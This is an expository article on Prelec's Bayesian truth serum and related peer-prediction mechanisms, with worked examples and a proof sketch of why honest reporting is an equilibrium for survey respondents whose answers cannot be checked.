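# The Bayesian truth serum for a single question: how it rewards honesty and why its equilibria are hard to characterise

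## How can anyone be paid for honesty when the answer cannot be checked?

The Bayesian truth serum is a scoring method for surveys whose answers nobody can verify. Dražen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at MIT, published it in *Science* in 2004. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and forecasts how the other respondents will answer it. An answer earns more when it is more common than the group forecast. Prelec proved that, under certain assumptions, a respondent who expects the others to be honest does best by being honest. Economists and computer scientists call the wider problem information elicitation without verification.

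Prelec had in mind questions such as "Will you vote in the next election?", "Is Picasso your favourite twentieth-century painter?" and "Will humanity survive past the year 2100?" Only the respondent knows the answer to the Picasso question. An organiser could later check the turnout register, but it records whether a person voted, and the survey asked whether they meant to. The survival question will be settled too late to pay most of the people who answer it today, and a bet on extinction has a further problem, because the disaster itself would prevent payment. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) gives an example of the same problem, in which a firm will pay someone next quarter for forecasting the firm's risk of bankruptcy. If the firm fails, she gets nothing whatever she forecast, so she should report zero risk regardless of what she believes.

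If the truth will come out soon, the organiser should wait and score people's answers against it. Comparing respondents with one another turns the survey into a game, as Lehmann points out, and this brings problems that scoring against the truth does not. A flat fee avoids the game, but it rewards neither lying nor honesty, so a respondent who needs a minute's effort to work out what she thinks has no reason to make it.

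### Paying for agreement

Without an answer key, an organiser can instead compare each answer with another respondent's. Suppose the organiser asks people whether they rank Picasso first, and pays one pound to everyone whose answer matches that of a randomly chosen other person. Before considering her own taste, a respondent guesses that 10 percent of people rank him first. She does rank him first, and takes this as some evidence that the taste is more common than she had thought, so perhaps she raises her estimate to 15 percent. An honest "yes" then wins the pound with probability 0.15, and a false "no" wins it with probability 0.85. Despite her higher estimate, she still expects to earn much more by lying, as would anyone who knows that they hold a minority view.

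Paying people when their answers match is called output agreement. In the ESP game, two players see the same image and score when they type the same word, and the game has produced labels for over a hundred million images. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, show that in general such games have an equilibrium in which players report only what is common knowledge between them, meaning what both know, know that the other knows, and so on. For example, a player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", because the other player may not know what a woodcock is. In another of their examples, two players reason back and forth about each other's likely answers and both end up giving the wrong answer, even though each is certain of the right one. "Bird" may be good enough for labelling photographs, but an opinion survey is meant to collect views that are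 not common knowledge, and those are the answers it loses if it pays for agreement.

### Signals, priors and equilibria

The Picasso lover needs a payment that depends on the shift in her estimate, from 10 to 15 percent, and not on whether the estimate is above or below one half. Designing one requires a description of what respondents know. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed the peer-prediction method, the main alternative to Prelec's, for product reviews. Its 2004 draft gives a small example of such a description, in which a product is either good or poor. A buyer of a good product has a high-quality experience, *h*, with probability 0.85, and a buyer of a poor one has it with probability 0.45. Otherwise the experience is *l*.

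A respondent's *signal* is her true private answer, before she decides what to report. In the example, it is the *h* or *l* that the buyer experienced. The *common prior* is the belief that everyone shares before learning their own signals. Here, all buyers give even odds that the product is good, so each expects *h* with probability 0.65. *Bayesian updating* is how a respondent revises that belief after learning her own signal. A buyer who experiences *l* lowers her probability that the product is good from 0.5 to 0.21, and her probability that the next buyer will experience *h* falls from 0.65 to 0.54. If she experiences *h* instead, her probability that the next buyer will too rises to 0.71.

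The signals are *conditionally independent*, which means that, given the product's true quality, one buyer's bad experience makes another's no more likely. Buyers who don't know the quality can still learn about each other's experiences from their own, because they all bought the same product. The organiser has only this indirect link to work with. Miller and colleagues call signals stochastically relevant when different signals lead to different beliefs about someone else's signal, and they prove that in their model this condition fails only by numerical coincidence.

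A set of reporting strategies is a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* when no respondent, given her signal, can raise her expected payment by changing her own strategy while the others keep theirs. The equilibrium is *strict* when any such change would lower her expected payment. Under a flat fee, honesty is an equilibrium but not a strict one. A mechanism is *truthful* when honest reporting by everyone is a strict Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

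A game that is truthful in this sense can also have other equilibria. In an *uninformative equilibrium* the answers do not depend on the signals, as when every buyer reports *h* regardless. In a *permutation equilibrium* everyone relabels the answers in the same way, say by swapping "yes" and "no", and is otherwise honest. Uninformative equilibria are almost unavoidable, although a designer can make them pay badly. Waggoner and Chen prove that one exists whenever the game would have an equilibrium without the signals, a condition that every game with finitely many players and reports meets.

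Waggoner and Chen also show that no mechanism can be truthful for every conceivable pattern of knowledge. If one respondent knows something and the others know nothing, their reports will be the same whatever she saw, so comparing her report with theirs cannot show whether she answered honestly or made her answer up. Every mechanism in this literature therefore assumes something about how respondents' signals relate to each other.

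### Scoring a forecast

Scoring rules can pick up small shifts in belief, and they predate the problem of rewarding honesty when answers cannot be checked. A *scoring rule* pays a forecaster according to the probabilities she stated and the outcome that followed. It is *strictly proper* if she can maximise her expected payment only by stating her true belief.

Not every plausible rule qualifies. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 0.7, and her pay is simply the probability she gave to whatever happens. Stating 0.7 earns her 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while stating certainty of rain earns 0.70. She should exaggerate. Two rules that remove this temptation, writing *q*ₖ for the probability she gave to the outcome *k* that occurred, are:

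Logarithmic: ln *q*ₖ

Quadratic: 2*q*ₖ − Σⱼ *q*ⱼ²

In the quadratic rule, the subtracted sum penalises a forecaster for concentrating her forecast. With two outcomes, a forecaster who believes *p* and states *q* expects a score of 1 − 2*p* + 2*p*² − 2(*p* − *q*)². Only the last term depends on *q*, and it lowers her expected score unless *q* = *p*. If the rain forecaster hedges at 0.5, her expected score falls by 2 × 0.2² = 0.08.

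The logarithmic rule's score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty for misplaced confidence has no limit, since the logarithm falls to minus infinity as the stated probability goes to zero. The rain forecaster expects a score of about −0.61 from honesty and −0.69 from saying 0.5. Negative scores are not a problem in practice, because an organiser can multiply all scores by a positive number and add a constant without changing the incentive, as long as respondents care only about their average payment and not about risk.

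### Measuring information

The expected loss from misreporting under the logarithmic rule has a name, *relative entropy*. It measures how far a forecast *q* lies from a distribution *p*:

D(*p*‖*q*) = Σₖ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *q*ₖ)

Relative entropy is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, which is why the logarithmic rule is strictly proper. The rain forecaster who said 0.5 lost 0.08, the relative entropy between her belief and her statement.

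*Mutual information* applies the same measure to a pair of signals X and Y. It is the relative entropy between how the two actually occur together and how they would occur together if they were unrelated:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(*x*, *y*) ln[P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) P(*y*))]

For two buyers of the product above it comes to about 0.015, a small number, because a single experience says little about the next person's. The *data-processing inequality* states that nobody can increase this quantity by tampering with one of the signals. If M is any rule, random or not, for turning X into something else, then

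I(M(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Suppose a buyer reports every *h* honestly but chooses her report by coin toss when she experiences *l*. The mutual information between her report and the other buyer's signal drops from 0.015 to 0.006. If she always reports *h*, it drops to zero. Swapping the two labels leaves it at 0.015, because anyone who knows about the swap can undo it.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, propose paying each respondent a measure of the mutual information between her report and a peer's. Lying is a kind of data processing, so it cannot increase that information or the payment. They also show how logarithmic scores connect to mutual information. In the product example, a forecaster who predicts the other buyer's signal from the prior alone averages −0.647 under the logarithmic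 rule, while one who first sees her own signal averages −0.632. The difference, 0.015, is the mutual information between the two buyers' signals.

### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues apply a scoring rule when no outcome can be observed by using another person's report in place of the outcome.

1. The organiser writes down the common prior: how likely each type of product is, and how often each type produces each signal.
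2. Every respondent reports a signal, *h* or *l*, and nothing more.
3. For each respondent the organiser picks a reference respondent, and computes what someone with the reported signal would believe about the reference respondent's signal. A report of *h* becomes the forecast "0.71 for *h*", and a report of *l* becomes "0.54 for *h*".
4. The organiser scores that forecast, by a strictly proper rule, against what the reference respondent actually reported.

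Honesty is then a strict equilibrium. A respondent's report selects a forecast from the organiser's list. If the reference respondent is honest, the forecast listed under her true signal matches her true belief, so strict propriety makes it her unique best choice. Stochastic relevance guarantees that no two signals share a forecast, so only an honest report selects it.

The disappointed buyer still thinks the next buyer was probably pleased, so she would say *h* if she were paid for agreement. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest *l* earns her −0.69 on average, while a false *h* earns −0.75 because it commits her to a forecast of 0.71, which she considers too high. She doesn't have to do the arithmetic, but she has to trust the organiser to do it correctly.

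That trust depends on the organiser knowing the prior. A review site can estimate a prior for the next product by counting how many past products pleased a tenth of their buyers, how many pleased two tenths, and so on. This can fail when respondents know something that the organiser left out. Miller and colleagues describe a reviewer on a grant panel who recognises the other names and concludes that 70 percent are economists. She may then prefer a false report if it leads the organiser to a forecast closer to her own. They suggest also asking respondents for such background beliefs, ideally before they encounter the product. But an organiser cannot reach people before they have a taste in painters, and for a question about the year 2100 there are no similar past questions to count.

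The method also has dishonest equilibria that pay better than honesty. If every buyer in the example reports *h*, each earns ln 0.71, about −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when all are honest. The data-processing inequality doesn't prevent this, because the organiser takes the forecasts from a fixed table built on the assumption that reports are honest, and keeps paying by that table even when the reports carry no information. Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, give a starker example in which customers review a plumber. Two matching reports of bad work pay each customer $2.62, two matching reports of good work pay each $1.54, and a mismatch pays nothing. If the others are honest, a customer expects to earn a dollar more by being honest than by lying, and honest customers average about $1.40. But if all the customers report bad work, each gets $2.62,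 even though three jobs in four are satisfactory.

Jurca and Faltings note that with two possible signals and a single reference report, at least one lying equilibrium always pays more than the honest one, whatever the numbers. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) counts all the equilibria for positively correlated two-valued signals and finds between seven and nine. Some require odd mixed strategies that nobody would coordinate on. The equilibria to worry about are those in which everyone gives the same answer, because respondents only have to agree on it beforehand. Miller and colleagues propose funding each respondent's payment out of another's, so that the total is always zero and respondents gain nothing by all colluding. Everyone saying *h* is still an equilibrium under that arrangement, and on average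 it pays as well as honesty.

Jurca and Faltings propose a stronger repair, which compares each report with at least four others and pays most when all but one of them match, since even an excellent plumber sometimes does a bad job. Another, by Kong and colleagues, chooses the scoring rule to suit the prior and fines a respondent whenever all the others agree. With enough respondents, this makes honesty the best-paid equilibrium. In both cases the organiser calculates the payments from the prior, so deterring collusion makes the method depend even more on knowing the prior, which a pollster asking about Picasso does not.

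Researchers needed a *detail-free* mechanism, one whose organiser does not have to know the common prior, and preferably one in which respondents could not gain by colluding. Prelec's paper, published a year before the final version of the peer-prediction paper, offered such a design for large groups of respondents. Each person gives an *answer report*, which may or may not be honest, and a *prediction report*, which is a forecast of the share of respondents who will give each answer. These forecasts replace the organiser's table.

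## How is a respondent's score calculated?

Suppose a pollster puts the Picasso question to a very large number of people. Each of them submits an answer report, "yes" or "no", and a prediction report, such as "12 percent will say yes and 88 percent will say no". From these reports the organiser computes two numbers for every possible answer *k*:

- *x̄*ₖ, the share of respondents who gave answer *k*
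- *ȳ*ₖ, the geometric mean of all the respondents' predictions for answer *k*

A geometric mean averages the logarithms of the predictions and then converts the result back. If half the respondents predict 5 percent and half predict 20 percent, the geometric mean is 10 percent, while the ordinary average is 12.5 percent. Now take one respondent who gave answer *j* and whose own predictions were *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. Her score is:

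ln(*x̄*ⱼ / *ȳ*ⱼ) + α Σₖ *x̄*ₖ ln(*y*ₖ / *x̄*ₖ)

The formula assumes the group is so large that one person's reports don't change the shares or the means. Small groups need a modified version.

The first term is the *information score*, which she receives for her answer. Prelec gives the example of an answer that 10 percent of respondents choose. If they predicted 5 percent, the answer is *surprisingly common* and scores ln(10/5), or about +0.69. If they predicted 25 percent, it scores ln(10/25), or about −0.92. Everyone who gives the same answer receives the same information score.

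The sum after α is the *prediction score*, which scores her forecast. It is minus the relative entropy between the actual shares and the shares she predicted, so its best possible value is zero (Radas and Prelec, 2019, *Whose data can we trust*). If 10 percent of people say yes to Picasso, a respondent who predicted 5 percent scores −0.02 and one who predicted 25 percent scores −0.07. The prediction score is the logarithmic scoring rule again, with the other respondents' answers as the outcomes.

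The organiser chooses α, the weight on the prediction score. Honesty is an equilibrium for any α above zero, but the choice of α affects how high respondents score in other equilibria. When α = 1, the scores of all respondents add up to zero. *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) used that value.

### A sample of one

The prediction score rewards an honest forecast because the logarithmic rule is strictly proper. It is less obvious why a respondent should expect her true answer to be the most surprisingly common one.

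The Picasso lover raised her estimate of the share who rank him first from 10 to 15 percent when she considered her own taste. Someone who doesn't rank him first should lower the estimate to about 9.4 percent, because the two estimates, weighted by the probability of each taste, must average the original 10 percent. So she expects 15 percent to say yes and most people to predict about 9.4 percent. If the share is 15 percent, the geometric mean of the predictions is 10.1 percent and "yes" earns +0.39. A false "no" earns −0.05, because 85 percent say no, while the geometric mean of the predictions for "no" is nearly 90 percent. She therefore does better by telling the truth, although she did much better by lying when the organiser paid for agreement.

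Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the argument in a general form, using the question "Have you ever exaggerated the deductions on your income tax return?" People who have done so ("rule benders") will predict more cheating than people who haven't ("sticklers"). A rule bender therefore expects the average prediction to fall between her own and the sticklers'. But she thinks her own prediction is the best one available, or she would have made a different one. She must then believe that the average is too low and that "yes" will be surprisingly common. By the same reasoning, a stickler expects "no" to be surprisingly common. The argument depends on the two groups predicting differently and both knowing it, whether or not either expects to be in the majority.

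A small model in Vanberg's *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect* puts numbers on this. The world is in one of two equally likely states, and each person's signal matches the state with probability *p*. A person then expects someone else to share her signal with probability *q* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Because the other person may have the opposite signal, she expects that person's forecast for her own signal to be only *q*² + (1 − *q*)² on average. If *p* is 0.8, she expects 68 percent of people to share her signal, but she expects people to predict only 56 percent on average.

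The same scoring formula can make "yes" the best answer for one person and "no" the best for another. Weaver and Prelec compare this to the SAT, the American college admission test. Two candidates who disagree about a question can't both be right, but each does best by giving the answer they believe. A low information score doesn't prove that a respondent lied, just as a wrong answer on the SAT doesn't prove that the candidate meant to get it wrong.

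### Do people reason this way?

The argument depends on people treating their own answer as evidence about everybody else's. Long before 2004, psychologists had found that people's forecasts of others' answers lean towards their own, but many psychologists regarded this as a mistake.

The best-known demonstration is *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), in which Ross, Greene and House asked 80 Stanford undergraduates to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The 48 who agreed estimated on average that 62 percent of students would agree, while the 32 who refused estimated 33 percent. In a questionnaire study of 34 habits, traits and opinions, students who placed themselves in a category estimated it to be larger than other students did for 32 of the items. Many of the differences were small, however, and none was statistically significant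 for everyday activities such as watching television. The effect is relative. In Ross and colleagues' example, a man who would walk a tightrope between two skyscrapers knows that few people would join him, but he finds the choice less strange than others do.

They called the effect false because the two groups' estimates can't both be right. Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon, objected in 1989 that people with different evidence ought to give different estimates. Dawes (1999), in *A message from psychologists to economists*, illustrates this with a bag of red and blue chips. One person draws a blue chip, another draws a red one, and each estimates the proportion of blue. Their estimates should differ, because if one draw should not change an estimate, neither should the next, and even a sample of 100,000 chips would be uninformative. A student's own decision to wear the board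 is like drawing one chip, and there is no reason for her to treat it as weaker evidence about Stanford students than the decision of the student before her.

The size of the effect at Stanford is not obviously irrational either. Someone who initially considers every proportion from 0 to 100 percent equally likely should, after one draw, estimate two thirds for the colour drawn and one third for the other. The students' estimates of 62 and 33 percent are close to that, although few of them can have begun with so little idea of what their classmates would do.

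For Dawes, a consensus effect is truly false only if people give their own response more weight than another person's. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, found that they do. They asked students at Brown University to estimate how many people would agree with each of 40 statements from a personality inventory, for which the true percentages were known. The students overestimated agreement with the statements they endorsed, relative to the others, and the bias persisted when the experimenters warned them about it and showed them the correct figure after each estimate. In a further experiment, it persisted even when subjects learned that 20 randomly chosen people had all given the same response.

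Engelmann and Strobel (2000) found the opposite in *The False Consensus Effect Disappears*, when they paid people for accurate estimates and showed them what a representative sample of others had chosen. According to Weaver and Prelec, many participants gave their own choice less weight than a stranger's. In *The False Consensus Effect* (2004), Engelmann and Strobel showed that the bias returns when people have to make a small effort to look up the information about others.

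This dispute may matter little to the truth serum. If people give their own answers too much weight, the forecasts of rule benders and sticklers are further apart than they should be, but each group still has reason to think that the others underestimate its numbers. Krueger and Clement's subjects also expected another person to show the bias, which suggests that people anticipate the gap between the groups' forecasts. The serum would fail if people ignored their own answers when forecasting, because everyone would then make the same forecast and nobody would expect their answer to be surprisingly common.

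Frank and colleagues found the lean in all three online experiments they ran to test for it, each with between 1,900 and 3,900 participants. In one, people chose how much they wanted to be paid for naming the capitals of twenty US states, and those who asked for more predicted that others would ask for more. The other two are weaker evidence. Participants reported the results of their own coin flips or dice rolls and were paid more for some results than others, and those who reported more heads predicted that others would report more. One person's coin flips don't help predict anyone else's, so the more likely explanation is that people who exaggerated expected others to do so too.

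### Prelec's coin

Prelec's coin example shows the whole calculation. A coin is either fair or always lands heads, and everyone thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. Each of a very large number of respondents privately sees one toss. That toss is the respondent's signal, and the question is whether it was heads or tails.

Suppose all the respondents are honest. A respondent who sees tails knows that the coin is fair and predicts that half the respondents will report tails. One who sees heads can't be sure which coin it is. Beforehand, the probability was 1/4 that the coin was fair and would land heads, and 1/2 that it was a coin that always lands heads, so she now gives the fair coin a probability of 1/3. She predicts that 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 of the respondents will report tails.

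If the coin is fair, half the respondents predict 1/2 for tails and half predict 1/6. The geometric mean of these predictions is √(1/2 × 1/6), about 0.289, and the actual share is 0.5, so tails has an information score of ln(0.5/0.289) = +0.549. For heads, the predictions are 1/2 and 5/6, with a geometric mean of 0.645, so the score is −0.255. If the coin always lands heads, everyone sees heads and predicts 5/6 for it. The actual share is 1, so its information score is ln(6/5) = +0.182.

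If the coin is fair, respondents who saw tails predict the shares exactly and get a prediction score of 0, while those who saw heads get ½ ln(1/3) + ½ ln(5/3) = −0.294. If the coin always lands heads, everyone gets a prediction score of ln(5/6) = −0.182.

| Coin | Toss seen | Information score | Prediction score | Total at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Tails | +0.549 | 0 | +0.549 |
| Fair | Heads | −0.255 | −0.294 | −0.549 |
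| Always heads | Heads | +0.182 | −0.182 | 0 |

The totals average zero in both states. With α at one half, they would average +0.07 if the coin is fair and +0.09 if it always lands heads, and the organiser would have to supply the difference.

No respondent gains by lying if the others answer honestly. A respondent who saw tails knows that the coin is fair, so she would score +0.549 for the truth and −0.255 for a false "heads". Payment for agreement would have given her no reason to prefer either answer, because half the others report each side. A respondent who saw heads gives a probability of 1/3 to the coin being fair and 2/3 to it always landing heads, so she expects ⅓ × (−0.255) + ⅔ × 0.182, about +0.04, from an honest answer. A false "tails" would earn her +0.549 if the coin is fair. But if the coin always lands heads, nobody else reports tails, so the share of tails is zero and her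 score is ln 0, which is minus infinity. Her expected score from lying is therefore minus infinity too.

### Who pays whom

The total scores add up to zero at α = 1 because every point that one respondent gains comes from another. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, in *Bayesian Truth Serum and Information Theory*, describe the score as the result of a series of duels. Each respondent gives every other respondent points according to how far she underestimated the share of people who chose the other's answer. If she predicted a share of *y*ₖ and the actual share is *x̄*ₖ, she gives ln(*x̄*ₖ / *y*ₖ) points, divided by the number of respondents. If she overestimated the share, the amount is negative, so the other respondent gives her points.

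If the coin is fair, a respondent who saw heads predicted a share of 1/6 for tails when the actual share is 1/2, so before the division she gives ln 3 = 1.099 points to each person who reported tails. She predicted too large a share for heads, so she receives 0.511 points from each person who reported heads. Respondents who saw tails predicted both shares correctly and give nothing. Someone who reported tails therefore receives 1.099 points from half the population and nothing from the other half, and the average, 0.549, is her information score. A respondent's information score is always the net amount she receives because of other people's predictions, and her prediction score is the net amount she gives because of her own, with the sign reversed.

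The score uses the geometric mean of the predictions because the organiser compares an answer's actual share with each person's prediction separately, on a logarithmic scale, and averaging logarithms produces a geometric mean. If the score used an ordinary average instead, the total points gained would no longer equal the total points lost.

Cvitanić and colleagues derive the logarithm from two requirements. A respondent who predicted the share exactly should pay nothing, and payments should add when probabilities multiply. For example, if one prediction is too low by a factor of two and another, about an unrelated matter, is too low by a factor of three, the implied prediction for both together is too low by a factor of six. The payment for this combined prediction should be the sum of the two separate payments. Among continuous functions, only multiples of ln(*x̄*ₖ / *y*ₖ) meet both requirements.

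### Zeros

Because of the logarithms, the formula needs conventions for answers that nobody gives and for predictions of 0 percent.

The lone false report of "tails" scores minus infinity only in Prelec's idealised population, where a single report leaves the share of tails at zero. In a survey of 100 people, if the organiser counts her own report, the share is 1 percent and she scores ln(0.01 / (1/6)), or about −2.8, which is still a heavy penalty but one an organiser can apply.

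An answer that nobody gives also appears in the sum for the prediction score, as zero multiplied by an infinite logarithm. The organiser counts this term as zero, the value it approaches as the answer's share shrinks to zero. The calculation for the coin that always lands heads used this convention, because everyone had predicted some tails and none appeared.

Predictions of 0 percent cause more trouble in practice. If one respondent predicts that nobody will say yes to Picasso and somebody does, her prediction score is minus infinity. The geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" also falls to zero, whatever the others predicted, and everyone who said yes earns plus infinity. One careless entry can make a whole survey's scores unusable. Radas and Prelec avoid this by changing predictions of 0 and 100 percent to 0.1 and 99.9 percent before scoring. With this change, if 99 people predict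 10 percent for an answer and one predicts zero, the geometric mean is about 9.5 percent, and the information score for that answer rises by less than 0.05.

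## Why is the honest answer the best reply to honest answers?

In the coin example, no respondent gains by lying when everyone else is honest. The first theorem in Prelec's 2004 paper extends this to every question that meets four conditions. The population must be very large, respondents must have a common prior, their signals must be conditionally independent, and the signals must be *impersonally informative*, which means that two respondents hold the same belief about the population exactly when they have the same signal. Under these conditions, honest answers and predictions by everyone form a strict Bayesian Nash equilibrium for any α above zero.

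In the proof, the population can be in one of several states. A state *s* is a list of the share of people who have each signal. The coin example has two states, one for each kind of coin.

- p(*k* | *s*) is the share of people with signal *k* in state *s*
- p(*s* | *i*) is the probability that a respondent with signal *i* gives to state *s*
- p(*k* | *i*) is the probability she gives to a randomly chosen other person having signal *k*

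Suppose everyone else is honest, and one respondent with signal *i* is deciding what to report.

### The prediction

In a very large population, a respondent's own answer doesn't change the share of people giving each answer. Her prediction score therefore depends only on her prediction, and her information score only on her answer, so she can choose the two separately.

In state *s* her prediction score, before the organiser multiplies it by α, is Σₖ p(*k* | *s*) ln *y*ₖ plus a term she cannot influence. She doesn't know the state, but averaging over the states turns each share p(*k* | *s*) into her own estimate p(*k* | *i*). Apart from that term, she expects

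Σₖ p(*k* | *i*) ln *y*ₖ

By Gibbs' inequality, the rule that relative entropy is never negative, this sum is largest when *y*ₖ = p(*k* | *i*) for every *k*. The inequality follows from the fact that ln *z* is never more than *z* − 1, and equals it only at *z* = 1. Putting *z* = *y*ₖ / p(*k* | *i*) and averaging over *k* gives

Σₖ p(*k* | *i*) ln(*y*ₖ / p(*k* | *i*)) ≤ Σₖ *y*ₖ − Σₖ p(*k* | *i*) = 1 − 1 = 0

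The left side reaches zero only if she states her true estimates, so every other prediction costs her something.

The Picasso lover has to report only one number per answer. She states 15 percent even if she thinks the share could easily be 5 or 30, because the score is linear in the actual shares, so only her average estimate matters. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities*, consider asking respondents for a probability for every possible set of shares, but conclude that this would probably be too complex to use.

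### The answer

Suppose the respondent has signal *i* and answers *j*. Prelec's proof takes her expected information score and rewrites it until Gibbs' inequality applies again.

**(a)** In a very large population of honest people, the share who answer *j* in state *s* is exactly p(*j* | *s*), with no sampling error. Because of the common prior, and because people with the same signal hold the same belief, everyone with signal *k* predicts p(*j* | *k*) for answer *j*. The logarithm of the geometric mean is the average of the logarithms of these predictions, so the respondent expects

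Σₛ p(*s* | *i*) Σₖ p(*k* | *s*) ln[p(*j* | *s*) / p(*j* | *k*)]

**(b)** Conditional independence means that, once the state is fixed, her own signal carries no further information about anyone else's. The product p(*s* | *i*) p(*k* | *s*) is then the probability she gives to the state being *s* and another person having signal *k*. The same probability can be split the other way, as p(*k* | *i*) p(*s* | *i*, *k*), where the last factor is what someone who knew both signals would believe about the state. The expectation becomes

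Σₖ p(*k* | *i*) Σₛ p(*s* | *i*, *k*) ln[p(*j* | *s*) / p(*j* | *k*)]

**(c)** Conditional independence also allows p(*j* | *s*) to be replaced by p(*j* | *s*, *k*). Bayes' rule then turns the fraction around:

p(*j* | *s*, *k*) / p(*j* | *k*) = p(*s* | *j*, *k*) / p(*s* | *k*)

**(d)** Substituting this gives

Σₖ p(*k* | *i*) Σₛ p(*s* | *i*, *k*) ln[p(*s* | *j*, *k*) / p(*s* | *k*)]

The inner sum is now a logarithmic score for a forecast of the state. Given another person's signal *k*, the respondent's true belief is p(*s* | *i*, *k*). If she answers *j*, she is scored as if she had forecast p(*s* | *j*, *k*), and the denominator doesn't depend on her answer. By Gibbs' inequality, she does best for every *k* when the forecast matches her belief, which it does if she answers *i*.

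We can apply the last formula to the coin example. A respondent who saw heads gives a probability of 5/6 to another person having seen heads. If the other person did see heads, someone who knew of both tosses would give the fair coin a probability of 1/5, while someone who knew only of the other person's toss would give it 1/3. The inner sum is then ⅕ ln(3/5) + ⅘ ln(6/5), or about 0.044. If the other person saw tails, that toss alone proves the coin fair, so the inner sum is zero. The respondent's expected score is therefore 5/6 × 0.044, or about 0.04, which matches the direct calculation. A false "tails" brings an infinite penalty because it amounts to forecasting that the coin cannot be the one that always lands heads.

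Conditional independence is a weaker demand than it may look. Cvitanić and colleagues start from exchangeability, the condition that shuffling the list of respondents would not change anyone's beliefs. For an infinite population, a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti then guarantees that the signals are independent given some state, as the proof requires. Cvitanić and colleagues also prove that an organiser who doesn't know the prior cannot make honesty an equilibrium by collecting answers alone, so the predictions are necessary.

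### What makes the optimum strict

Subtracting the expected score for answering *j* from the score for answering *i* leaves an average of relative entropies:

Σₖ p(*k* | *i*) D(p(· | *i*, *k*) ‖ p(· | *j*, *k*))

This loss from lying is never negative, and it is zero only if signals *i* and *j* lead to the same belief about the state whichever other signal *k* is added to them. Adding *k* multiplies the probability of each state by the share of people who have *k* in that state, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If every signal occurs in every state, this cannot make two different beliefs equal. (If a signal is missing from some states, as tails is for the coin that always lands heads, the other choices of *k* still separate the two beliefs, or the loss is infinite.) The loss is therefore zero only if *i* and *j* lead to the same belief about the state before *k* is added, which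 cannot happen if signals are impersonally informative.

Kong and Schoenebeck's version of the condition requires people with different signals to expect different shares for at least one answer. Under the other assumptions, the two versions are equivalent. Suppose that *i* and *j* led to identical predictions for every answer, and let *u* be p(*i* | *s*)/p(*i*) − p(*j* | *s*)/p(*j*), where p(*i*) and p(*j*) are the probabilities of the signals before anyone learns theirs. Identical predictions mean that *u* multiplied by any answer's share averages to zero across the states. Since *u* is a weighted difference of two of those shares, *u*² also averages to zero. Then *u* is zero in every state, and the two signals lead to the same belief about the state. Any difference in belief that matters to the theorem will therefore show up in honest predictions.

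### The same result by reversing a forecast

Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, prove a lemma that explains why the algebra works. Alice forecasts what Bob will report. She then learns Chloe's report and revises her forecast. Bob's pay is the logarithm of the revised probability of his report minus the logarithm of the first one, so he earns money when Chloe's information makes his report look more likely. Writing *a*, *b* and *c* for their three signals, Bayes' rule gives

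P(*b* | *a*, *c*) / P(*b* | *a*) = P(*c* | *a*, *b*) / P(*c* | *a*)

The left side is how much Alice's forecast of Bob improves. The right side is how much learning Bob's signal improves a forecast of Chloe. The logarithmic rule scores Bob as if he had forecast Chloe's report, and his own report determines which forecast it uses. He wants that forecast to be accurate, so he reports his signal honestly.

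In Miller and colleagues' method, the organiser had to work out such forecasts from a known prior. Here, the organiser can work them out from Alice's two forecasts using Bayes' rule.

In the truth serum, Bob is the respondent whose answer the organiser is scoring, Alice is any other respondent, and Chloe stands for all the others together. Alice's prediction report is the first forecast. The revised forecast is the actual share of people who gave Bob's answer. In a large population of similar people, even someone who had seen all the other answers could not predict Bob's answer better than that. Averaging ln(share / prediction) over all possible Alices gives the information score. Schoenebeck and Yu trace a special case of the lemma to a working paper that Prelec wrote more than twenty years ago on what he called information pump games.

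The reversal depends on the logarithm. Bayes' rule makes the two *ratios* equal, and only a logarithmic score depends on the forecasts through their ratio. Schoenebeck and Yu give a counterexample for the quadratic rule, in which Alice has no private information and the signals of Bob and Chloe have these joint probabilities:

| | Chloe has 1 | Chloe has 2 | Chloe has 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob has 1 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
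| Bob has 2 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Bob has 3 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

If Bob is paid the improvement in a quadratic score, he averages 0.0878 by being honest and 0.0990 by reporting 2 whenever his signal is 1.

The quadratic rule rewards changes in percentage points. When Bob's signal is 1, he expects Chloe's information to raise the forecast for answer 1 by 0.8 points on average, and the forecast for answer 2 by 2.2 points. Most of the second increase comes from cases where Chloe has signal 3, when the forecast for answer 2 jumps from 27 to 51 percent. In the other cases it falls by about half, but the quadratic rule penalises this only lightly because the forecast was just 27 percent to begin with. The logarithmic rule penalises a halving as much as it rewards a doubling. Under it, Bob with signal 1 expects +0.01 from the truth and −0.13 from the lie, and the same lying strategy lowers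 his overall average from 0.168 to 0.112.

Kong and Schoenebeck show that replacing the logarithm in the information score with another convex function still leaves the average information score at least as high under honesty as in any equilibrium. But honesty may no longer be an equilibrium, which makes this property much less useful.

### When everyone knows the frequencies

The theorem guarantees that lying lowers a respondent's expected score, but the reduction can be tiny. Suppose a survey asks people whether they are men or women. Everyone already knows the shares almost exactly, so a respondent learns almost nothing about the population from her own gender.

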